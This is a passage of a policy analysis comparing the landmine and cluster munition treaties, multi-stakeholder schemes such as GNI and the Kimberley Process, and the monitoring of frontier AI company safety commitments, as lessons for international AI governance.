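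The Americans later dropped the Korean exception and asked to delay some of the treaty's duties by nine years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of their requests, and President Bill Clinton discussed a compromise by telephone with Canada's prime minister. But most delegations would not change their positions, and the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it expected to lose.

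Selebi never called a vote. The two-thirds rule let him and the colleagues helping him declare the majority view and move on, whereas under consensus one objection would have stopped them. This fits Tallberg's expectation that majority voting gives a chair more freedom. Selebi finished ahead of schedule, and the conference adopted the treaty on September 18.

According to the Mail & Guardian, he told reporters that what mattered was "a good treaty, not numbers", and predicted that the United States would join within a few years, which it still hasn't done. But an exception for the Americans would not have been worth making, because delegates did not think it would bring in Russia or China, and every other army guarding a difficult border would have had grounds to ask for one too.

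### Cluster munitions

Norway used the same method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over an area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. A CCW conference in 2006 had refused to negotiate on these weapons. On the conference's last day, Norway announced a separate process with a core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru.

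Forty-six states endorsed the goal of a treaty on cluster munitions in February 2007. As in the landmine negotiations, governments had to sign a declaration before they could take part fully in the final talks. The core group kept a single draft, because bracketed alternatives keep the weakest options under discussion. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin without a vote, although the rules allowed one. The United States, Russia and China stayed out.

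### What the treaties changed

The landmine treaty took effect in March 1999, after 121 governments signed it in December 1997. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the membership at 162 states. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields.

In 1997, the Arms Control Association listed 17 states that were unlikely to sign the Mine Ban Treaty that December. Some of them joined later, including Greece, Turkey, Iraq and Sri Lanka. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and both Koreas have not joined.

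Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. When the treaty was adopted, RFE/RL (1997) put casualties from landmines alone at about 26,000 a year, but that was a rough estimate and the 2025 figure counts recorded cases, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure the decline. Half of the recorded casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

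The treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in mid-2025 that they would withdraw, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and has since made and used mines.

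The withdrawal clause probably encouraged early exits. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban just when it mattered, but the clause means a government worried about invasion has to leave while it is still at peace.

The cluster munitions treaty shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. By 2022 members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, and there were no reports of any member using the weapons after the treaty's adoption. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, where both sides use the weapons and neither has joined the treaty.

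The treaties greatly changed their members' conduct, at least until some members felt threatened by a holdout. The evidence that the treaties restrained the holdouts is weaker. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent antipersonnel mines there in 2024. Some stigma probably exists, because many non-members stopped producing mines and 15 either produce them or keep the option open. But the stigma did not stop Russia or the United States once they saw a military need.

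### Human Rights Watch's four conditions

Human Rights Watch compared these two treaties with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and concluded that four things made all three succeed: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear and ambitious deadlines, and a commitment to inclusivity. It wanted states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. Human Rights Watch had co-founded the landmine campaign, and all three cases it chose produced a treaty. By "success" it mostly meant a strong text adopted quickly, which is only part of what a frontier AI commitment needs.

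*Common purpose* clearly speeds up negotiation. At Ottawa and Oslo it came from the declarations that governments had to sign, which partly served to select who took part. The nuclear treaty shows the limits of this selection. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away, 122 other states agreed on a complete ban within months, and no nuclear-armed state has joined since.

The evidence that *voting* mattered is indirect, since neither the landmine conference nor the cluster munitions conference held a vote. The American withdrawal from Oslo is good evidence that the prospect of a vote mattered. The nuclear treaty needed a vote because the Netherlands opposed the text and could have blocked it under consensus.

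Deadlines helped in all three cases, which took between seven and 15 months. But the CCW's members missed the deadline that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The EU also had a date for the final negotiation of its space code. A deadline seems to work when the states that accept it can finish without the ones that don't.

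*Inclusivity* is the least certain of the four. Campaigners and the ICRC improved the landmine text, and mine survivors helped keep delegates focused on the victims. But the nuclear negotiators closed their final drafting sessions to civil society and still produced a treaty. Inclusivity also conflicts with common purpose, since 59 of the states that came to Brussels did not sign the declaration and so had no vote in Oslo.

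In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, Wanmingkhwan Kamnerdrat (2026), a student of international relations, argues that the landmine campaign could show governments people already maimed by mines, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons were mostly warning about the future. The list omits this condition. The landmine campaigners also persuaded France and the UK to break with the United States. The campaign against autonomous weapons has not moved any permanent member of the Security Council away from the CCW, and its academics and advocacy groups disagree about whether to talk about arms races or only about civilians.

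Frontier AI has the same problem. Its worst possible harms have not happened, and people who worry about them disagree over whether to ask for audits, a pause or a ban.

### Whether a ban could bind developers in the holdouts

No treaty could directly bind a developer whose home state refused to join, but a ban might still influence the developer through stigma. The law of war has some encouraging precedents. Maslen and Herby note that two major powers voted against a ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets in 1899, and that many states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas. Most states observed both rules anyway.

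But landmines were a much easier subject for a treaty without the holdouts. Mozambique's farmers are safer when their country gives up mines and clears its fields, whatever Russia does, but nobody is safer when a country with no frontier developer promises not to train dangerous models. Mines were also a minor weapon that rich armies could largely replace, while AI companies and their governments regard frontier models as the most valuable technology they have. And the definition of a mine has lasted nearly 30 years, whereas a definition of a dangerous model based on computing power might need revision every year or two.

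The landmine treaty's clause on assistance is more relevant to AI than its ban on mines. Members may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. This affected the United States through its NATO allies, which had to consider whether American mines could cross their territory. An AI treaty could likewise forbid members to host data centres for untested models, sell the chips to train them, or let companies offer them to the public. Members would have to regulate only their own territory and exports, not a foreign company's conduct in its home country.

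### The case for a treaty led by middle powers

Middle powers are countries that have considerable economic or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should use their combined weight to set common safety standards for AI companies. Their most specific proposal, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), is to admit a developer to all these markets only if it accepts testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

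The EU code supports this proposal, since most leading Western developers accepted outside testing to comply with the law of one large market. A company could more easily give up Brazil or Korea alone than a bloc that also included India, Japan and Europe. Preparing one set of tests for the whole bloc would also save the company money.

Middle powers also control essential parts of the chip supply. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals. If these governments acted together, they could slow any developer that depends on new chips, wherever it is based.

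The superpowers may not act first. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article published after the New Delhi summit, argues that each can use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. A treaty with audits, trained inspectors and shared testing laboratories would at least be ready for them to join if their views changed.

### The case against

Other countries, in turn, depend on the United States and China. The two host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models against 13 from everyone else, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. *Capability club* adds that Washington has already used its technological lead to seek trade and regulatory concessions from the UK. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman calls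 smaller nations "already dangerously dependent".

A government can also take away the product that a middle power is trying to regulate. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. If Washington did that in response to a treaty, hospitals and companies in the member countries would lose their tools, and those countries' governments would face pressure at home to give in.

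Chips are harder to use as leverage than a list of suppliers suggests. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say over where they go. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and would be reluctant to cut off leading American companies. China is building its own supply chain, and a cutoff would give it another reason to hurry.

Rules on market access also don't cover models that a company doesn't release. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model, so a rule about sales in Tokyo or Paris would not have covered it.

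A middle-power treaty therefore looks most promising for testing and auditing products on sale, because companies want the customers and the cost of compliance is modest. It looks weak for stopping a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou, which would require either that the chip suppliers accept serious American retaliation or that the United States and China agree.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest case for the idea. It argues that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that middle powers can preserve some technological choice by working together. That goal is reasonable, but it is mostly about access to AI, and governments seeking access may be reluctant to threaten the companies that provide it.

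### Red lines without a convener

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced bans on certain AI behaviors and uses. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human oversight.

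The call had a clear deadline, like Axworthy's in 1996. But Axworthy was a foreign minister who could host the signing, and Austria had a draft ready within weeks. No government did either for the red lines, and with less than a month of 2026 left, no agreement is in sight. The Geneva summit in June 2027 may be a second chance. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive there with agreed red lines, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help bring them together.

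### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been talking to each other instead. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control".

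Voice of America reported in November that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Rachman concluded that "nothing of significance was agreed" in Shenzhen. That seems right about the texts, though two years earlier even a shared vocabulary of guardrails would have been notable.

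Neither the United States nor China has shown interest in a treaty that others write. The United States rejects centralised oversight of AI and has opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. China is more comfortable with international institutions and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025, but it is unlikely to accept limits that don't also bind American developers.

### Treaties with triggers

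Some proposals try to get around this reluctance by delaying the burdensome duties until a stated condition about danger or membership is met.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, has proposed a conditional treaty of the first sort. Governments would promise now to halt unsafe training later if their AI safety institutes judged that developers were close to losing control of their systems. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign and expect never to have to halt training. By contrast, the Persuasion article proposes that governments prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without waiting for such a finding.

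A membership trigger eases the fear of going first by delaying a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined. The landmine treaty took effect after any 40 states had ratified it, so no single holdout could delay it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which have refused. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A middle-power AI treaty could use a similar formula and start restricting sales only once its members accounted for, say, half of the leading developers' foreign revenue, so that India would not have to close its market while Japan's stayed open.

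Unlike a membership trigger, a danger trigger has the weakness that somebody must decide that the danger has arrived. Suppose all 30 states in the earlier example sign a conditional treaty, and their safety institutes must agree before training stops. The two states with nine of the ten developers could veto the halt if the institutes decide by consensus. A two-thirds rule would let the other 28 impose it, which would give those two good reason not to sign.

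## The place of civil society: vote, seat or comment

A decision rule only helps parties that have a vote, and campaign groups, unions and charities seldom have one. They may instead have a non-voting seat or a right to comment on drafts, or they may only be able to apply pressure from outside. If the developers' draft doesn't require them to publish their outside auditors' reports, for example, a consumer group that wants this usually can't vote to add it.

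A civil society group with a *vote* may be able to delay the text until the developers offer a concession, but under a simple majority eight developers can outvote it without discussing its objection. The private security association avoids this by requiring some support from each of companies, governments and civil society.

A group with a *seat but no vote* can't stop the developers, but it can hear their reasons. If the developers worry that a report could show hackers where a company is weak, the group can propose publishing a summary without those passages. The landmine campaigners had no vote, but they helped remove the word "primarily" from the treaty's definition of a mine.

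A *right to comment* lets the group send the same proposal in writing, but the group may never learn the developers' real objection. Comments are more useful when the drafters allow enough time and explain their decisions, as the chairs of the EU code partly did.

Outside pressure can change what a company will accept, for instance if customers and legislators start asking why the audits are secret. But it gives a civil society group little control over the wording, so the company might agree to "publish findings" and release a single paragraph.

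A group can have more power at one stage than at another, because the people who write a text often do not run the scheme afterwards. A group that accepts a seat may have to keep what it hears confidential, which weakens its ability to apply pressure.

### A treaty drafted behind closed doors

The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty gave civil society a seat at the talks but drafted the text in separate meetings that excluded it. The fullest account is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, based on documents and seven interviews.

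A committee of the Council's 46 member states began work on the treaty in 2022. The members had votes, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the full sessions, but none could join the group that drafted the text. That group's documents were classified, so a campaign organisation could not show them to its own members for advice. The committee sent drafts to these representatives for comment but gave them little time to reply, and campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud to make sure officials had noticed them.

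Accounts differ on who asked for drafting to be limited to states. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, says Washington requested it. Hoxtell says the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first favoured open drafting but gave way when the United States, the UK and some EU members pushed for confidentiality. Officials said a group of states alone would work faster and speak more frankly, since negotiating positions had been leaking. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the committee's own terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

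The largest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted them covered by default, with each state free to exempt itself. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted them left out unless a state chose to include them. The American position mostly prevailed. The treaty covers public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each state decides whether to apply the treaty's obligations or deal with the risks in some other way, and must state its choice when it ratifies. Hoxtell calls this clause an opt-in, while Javadi calls it an opt-out. A frontier developer selling a chatbot to the public therefore has no new duties unless a government decides to create them.

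Hoxtell still considers the treaty an impressive achievement because it is the first binding international agreement on AI and its general principles should age well. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, GPPi's March 2026 summary of the study, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the treaty less effective. It also finds that limited participation by outsiders and the absence of China raise doubts about the treaty's legitimacy, and that its value will depend on ratification outside Europe.

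### Whether the closed room weakened the text

Most of the evidence contradicts the idea that governments let companies off because campaigners were not there to object.

American officials had made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI. The Biden administration had no general AI law and could do little about private companies through executive orders. Campaigners knew about this position and attacked it publicly during the talks. They would have had no vote in the drafting group either, so they could have argued with the Americans there but not stopped them.

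Companies were shut out of the same room but still got nearly everything they wanted, because powerful governments already agreed with them. Hoxtell reports that company representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and that fewer of them attended after the July 2023 draft.

The national security exemption is harder to blame on the United States, which wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. Campaigners also wanted it covered, but they lost because EU members had insisted on keeping the subject out of the EU's own AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The campaigners got only a sentence saying that exempt activities are conducted in line with international law.

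Closing the talks probably did more damage to the details. Campaigners won a requirement for states to assess risks to human rights and democracy, and some language on environmental assessments in the official commentary. With earlier access to the drafts and time to consult lawyers, they might have won several more clauses like these, on points that no large government cared enough to resist. Governments also complained that leaks were complicating the talks, which suggests that publicity was having some effect before they restricted it.

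American influence better explains the gap on companies and also helps explain the secrecy. The EU gave way because it wanted a treaty that many countries would join, and its own members would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Javadi thinks the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify. If so, Europe weakened the treaty in return for a signature that doesn't bind the United States to carry it out.

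### A vote without the facts

Civil society has more formal power in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) than in any of the AI commitments described so far. Internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded GNI in 2008, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist. Member companies promise to respect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand user data or order censorship. All four groups sit on the board, which decides whether each company is keeping its promise.

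An independent assessor examines each company every two to three years (GNI, *The Assessment Toolkit*, 2025). The assessor reviews the company's policies, then studies particular cases to see how the company applied GNI's principles (GNI, *Foster Accountability*). The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the report reaches the board (GNI, *Assessment FAQ*). More recently, GNI opened the first round of judgment to a committee that any member can join if it accepts training and confidentiality rules (GNI, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*).

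A campaign group on the Global Network Initiative's board sees far more than it could learn from outside. But the board asks only whether a company is making a good faith effort and improving over time, so a company can handle a case badly and still pass. All five companies assessed in 2015 and 2016 passed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. The public gets a summary report, while the full assessments stay confidential because they discuss sensitive government requests.

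The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped negotiate GNI's principles and was a member from the start. It resigned in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began revealing how the agency obtained data from internet companies. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) praised the collaboration between companies and campaigners but objected to taking part while it was "not privy to the serious compromises" that member companies might have to make. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover what governments did in secret.

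More votes on the board would not have solved EFF's problem. The companies were blocked from sharing crucial information with the other members, so EFF could have voted to approve a company's conduct without knowing about the most important part.

Frontier AI could easily produce the same situation. Developers already share unreleased models with government testers, and some of the results concern weapons. A campaigner on a supervisory board might have to judge whether a developer had handled a dangerous capability properly even though the evidence was classified. Giving a few board members security clearance would help, but they still couldn't tell the public why they had approved or condemned a company.

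Other members left GNI later. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it had spent a year urging GNI to become stronger. Human Rights in China, a founding member, also resigned that July and stressed the need for meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability (HRIC, 2016). Most of the larger companies stayed, and GNI is still active. In November 2026 it published an analysis of its latest public assessment report, which is listed on its *HRDD* page.

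### Observers in the diamond trade

Civil society groups have a seat in the Kimberley Process, which campaigners helped start, but only governments can vote. In 1998 the British group Global Witness reported that rebels in Angola were funding their war with diamonds, and the industry began to fear a consumer boycott. Since 2003, member governments have certified that their exports of rough diamonds are conflict-free and have refused to trade them with countries outside the scheme.

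Abbott and Snidal placed the Kimberley Process in the zone of their governance triangle where states, firms and NGOs share control, but the three do not share it equally. Governments make decisions by consensus. The diamond industry and a coalition of civil society groups are observers, who join working groups and inspection visits and can speak at meetings.

The governments defined conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. That definition fit Angola well but left out violence by a government's own forces. In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields and, by Human Rights Watch's estimate, killed more than 200 people. Campaigners wanted the Kimberley Process to keep Marange diamonds off the market. After long arguments, the governments agreed in November 2011 to allow exports. Global Witness left the following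 month, saying the scheme had failed to deal with the links between diamonds, violence and tyranny.

Because the scheme decides by consensus, a vote would have let the campaigners block that decision. Governments would have been reluctant to give them one for the same reason. The scheme works only if nearly every country that mines, cuts or sells diamonds belongs to it, and some of those countries would probably have stayed out if a British campaign group could veto their exports.

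Global Witness drew publicity by leaving, but the definition of conflict diamonds did not change. Reform talks that ended in 2019 kept the wording about rebel movements. By then customers had been hearing for 16 years that certified diamonds were conflict-free, and the remaining members could keep telling them so without Global Witness.

### Two months after Christchurch

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread faster than the platforms could remove them. Two months later, Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris with the support of 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies.

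The companies promised to act against the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, and review how their algorithms might lead people to such material. Governments promised to enforce their laws and address the causes of extremism. The two governments had settled nearly all of this with the companies within weeks. Civil society groups met Ardern in Paris the day before the launch, too late to change much.

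They complained, among other things, that the text didn't define terrorist and violent extremist content, so a government could apply the phrase to its opponents. They also knew that in 2017 YouTube's automatic filters had removed many videos that Syrian groups were keeping as evidence of war crimes, a problem that officials in a hurry could overlook. People who had lost those videos could have explained, before the wording was settled, why a promise to remove violent material quickly needed safeguards.

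The hosts had a fair reason to hurry, since attention and sympathy were making companies unusually willing to agree. Afterwards they helped set up a network of civil society organisations to advise governments and companies on carrying out the Call in line with human rights and a free and open internet. This role is useful because the Call's effect depends heavily on how companies write their rules and adjust their filters. But others wrote the commitments, and the governments and companies can decline the network's advice.

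A government responding to an AI disaster would probably do much the same. It could avoid some of the trouble by choosing a few civil society advisers in advance, so that they could read a draft within a day.

### The review of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School in 2010, spent a decade studying what it calls multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), schemes in which companies share control with other groups. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 MSIs that set international standards affecting human rights, including GNI and the private security code but not the Kimberley Process.

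The researchers analysed more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' rules and policies, reviewed existing studies, and interviewed hundreds of people over the years. They judged each scheme by whether it protects *rights-holders*, the people whose rights a company might violate, such as farm workers, families living near a mine or internet users.

| What MSI Integrity looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
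| Industry and civil society both on the main decision-making body | 98% of schemes that disclose its membership |
| Affected people on that body | 13% of the same schemes |
| Monitoring reports published online | Half of the schemes reviewed that monitor compliance |
| A list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 schemes that can discipline members |
| Outcomes of complaints disclosed | 7 of the 27 schemes with a complaints procedure |
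| Direct measurement of effects on rights-holders in the past five years | 5 of the 20 oldest schemes |

MSI Integrity concluded that the experiment had failed to protect people or hold companies to account. It thought the schemes were good places for companies and campaigners to learn from each other and build trust, but that governments should treat a scheme's existence as a sign that a law is missing. The first two rows of the table show that nearly every scheme had civil society groups on its board but very few included the people those groups were supposed to protect, a problem that adding more campaign groups might not fix.

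Several of those who replied had helped build or run such schemes. ETI, one of the 40, accepted many of the criticisms but pointed out that the label covers very different organisations. ISEAL, an association of bodies that set sustainability standards, cited a library of more than 700 studies in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, some of which found benefits such as higher profits for small farmers and better protection of tree cover. Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of GNI, argued in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the schemes were meant to supplement governments and that "rights not violated" are especially hard to demonstrate.

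Freeman's last point leads to a stronger objection. MSI Integrity asked whether people were protected, and did not measure whether companies behaved better than they would have without the scheme. If inspectors find forced labour at 10% of a scheme's farms and at 20% of similar farms outside it, the scheme has failed to protect the workers on that 10%, but it may also have halved the problem. King and Lenox could test for such a difference among chemical companies because they also had data on non-members. MSI Integrity relied mainly on the schemes' design and public documents, and acknowledged that it lacked the means to measure effects on the ground for all 40.

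In *Rethinking MSIs*, Evans and Ostrow, writing for MSI Integrity, argue that three decades of trying multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) were enough. They describe interviews with almost 120 workers and residents in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon, few of whom had heard that they could complain to the MSIs covering nearby companies. Evans thinks MSIs can do some good while companies are willing to change, but little once that willingness runs out.

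The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A government deciding whether a scheme can replace a law needs to know whether people are safe, and MSI Integrity's evidence on that is discouraging. A campaign group deciding whether to join needs to know whether its presence would improve companies' conduct, which the review can't establish. Both questions matter for frontier AI, but the first is more pressing where a single failure could harm a great many people. Halving the number of developers that skip a test for biological weapons would be an improvement, but those that still skipped it could cause a disaster.

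### What taking part costs

The most obvious burden for a campaign group is time. MSI Integrity found that running these schemes takes technical knowledge, money and many meetings, and that reforms come slowly because they usually need companies' support. A company that opposes a change can ask for another consultation and pay its staff to attend, while a charity with two specialists has to take them off other work. Campaign groups must also agree among themselves first, and a group worried about extinction may have different priorities from one worried about surveillance.

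The resource gap is likely to be worse in frontier AI because few people outside the companies can assess a claim about a model's capabilities, and developers and governments want to hire those who can. Paying civil society groups from a common fund that no single developer controls would ease the problem. The complaints about the EU code suggest that equal access to the drafters matters too.

Civil society groups also risk their reputations, which are harder to recover. Companies benefit from being able to say that human rights groups sit on the board, even if those groups lost every important argument. MSI Integrity warns that weak standards can give the impression that somebody is dealing with a problem. A group that stays in such a scheme lends its reputation to the text, but if it leaves, it loses its access.

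Leaving also seems to have little effect once a scheme is established. EFF left GNI and Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, both for good reasons that they explained publicly, but both schemes carried on. Campaigners have more bargaining power before they join, when the companies still need their endorsement. That is the time to ask for the right to publish a dissent alongside the text, and for a list of the information that companies must share with them.

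## Checking whether commitments are kept

Most frontier AI commitments do not make anyone responsible for checking whether companies follow them. A campaign group that wins a strong clause therefore still needs someone to check compliance.

Rost borrows a definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. A monitor who only watches and reports provides the first part. The other two usually require a regulator, a court or an important customer.

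### Why drafters leave the job empty

A convener needs signatures by a set date, and a monitor makes them harder to get because companies would rather avoid inspection. The convener may not want a monitor either, since a minister who takes credit when companies sign would share the embarrassment if an inspector later found that half of them had done nothing. Monitoring also takes years of staff time and money, which a summit series that changes host every time does not have.

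Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the G7 published its code in October 2023 and undertook in March 2024 to develop monitoring. Companies could not file reports until February 2025. The Seoul hosts set a deadline for safety frameworks but appointed nobody to record who met it. The most useful list is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR, a non-profit evaluator, compiles on its own initiative.

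A monitor who arrives late has to work with wording that somebody else chose, often without thinking about evidence.

### Vague promises and dated ones

In 2023 the White House signatories agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A monitor would have to decide what empowering means, how much of it is enough, and which company document would prove it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is much easier to check. So is a goal that Anthropic set itself in February 2026, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal concerns jailbreaks that get past the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons, and the standard is the company's "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding such jailbreaks.

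| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Empower safety teams | Publish a safety framework | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants combined |
| Date | None | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Evidence | Unspecified | The document | A report comparing the two sets of findings |
| Who can check | Anyone willing to invent a standard first | Anyone | Anthropic |

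Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Because the goal specified the comparison in advance, the company could not easily substitute a more flattering one. But Anthropic itself ran the comparison and judged the result.

The wording of a commitment's scope can also prevent a monitor from checking whether it was kept. The July 2023 version of the White House text covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model released by then. A signatory that never built such a model could argue that the promises never applied to it. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

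A drawback of precise wording is that the easiest things to observe may not be the most important. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is impossible to know whether the company would stop training a dangerous model until it has one.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues conducted the fullest study of compliance with any frontier AI commitment, scoring all 16 companies that signed the White House text. They turned its eight promises into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and wrote a test for each indicator. For the clause on safety teams, they asked whether a company identified such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or authority.

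They then searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, using a language model to find documents they might have missed. A company got one point for an indicator if those publications showed it had taken the action described in the passage, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

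The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%. Half of them made no audio or image models but received the points anyway, which raised the average. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment. Public reporting came next at 64%. Every company described what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway.

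On average, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for all the risks the text lists, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

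These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish anything, so a company that guarded its weights well but did not say so would score zero for that. Companies also have a better excuse for silence about security than about any other subject. A score can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

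The study also has no baseline, so it can't show which of the promised actions companies were already taking in July 2023 or would have taken without signing. The 53% is best understood as the share of the promises for which a diligent outsider could find evidence 17 months after the first companies signed. Even if the companies kept every promise, that is a poor result for commitments meant to earn public trust.

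Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing, saying what they did about each promise and what they changed. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. The other signatories could publish similar pages without revealing any secrets.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

By March 2025, the month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to METR (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists nothing for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

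The number was still 12 in December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still advising Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. The deadline evidently prompted companies willing to meet it, several of which published in the last days before the summit, but it had no effect on the others once it had passed.

The Seoul text requires signatories to publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and commit not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risk below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 documents.

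| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that don't |
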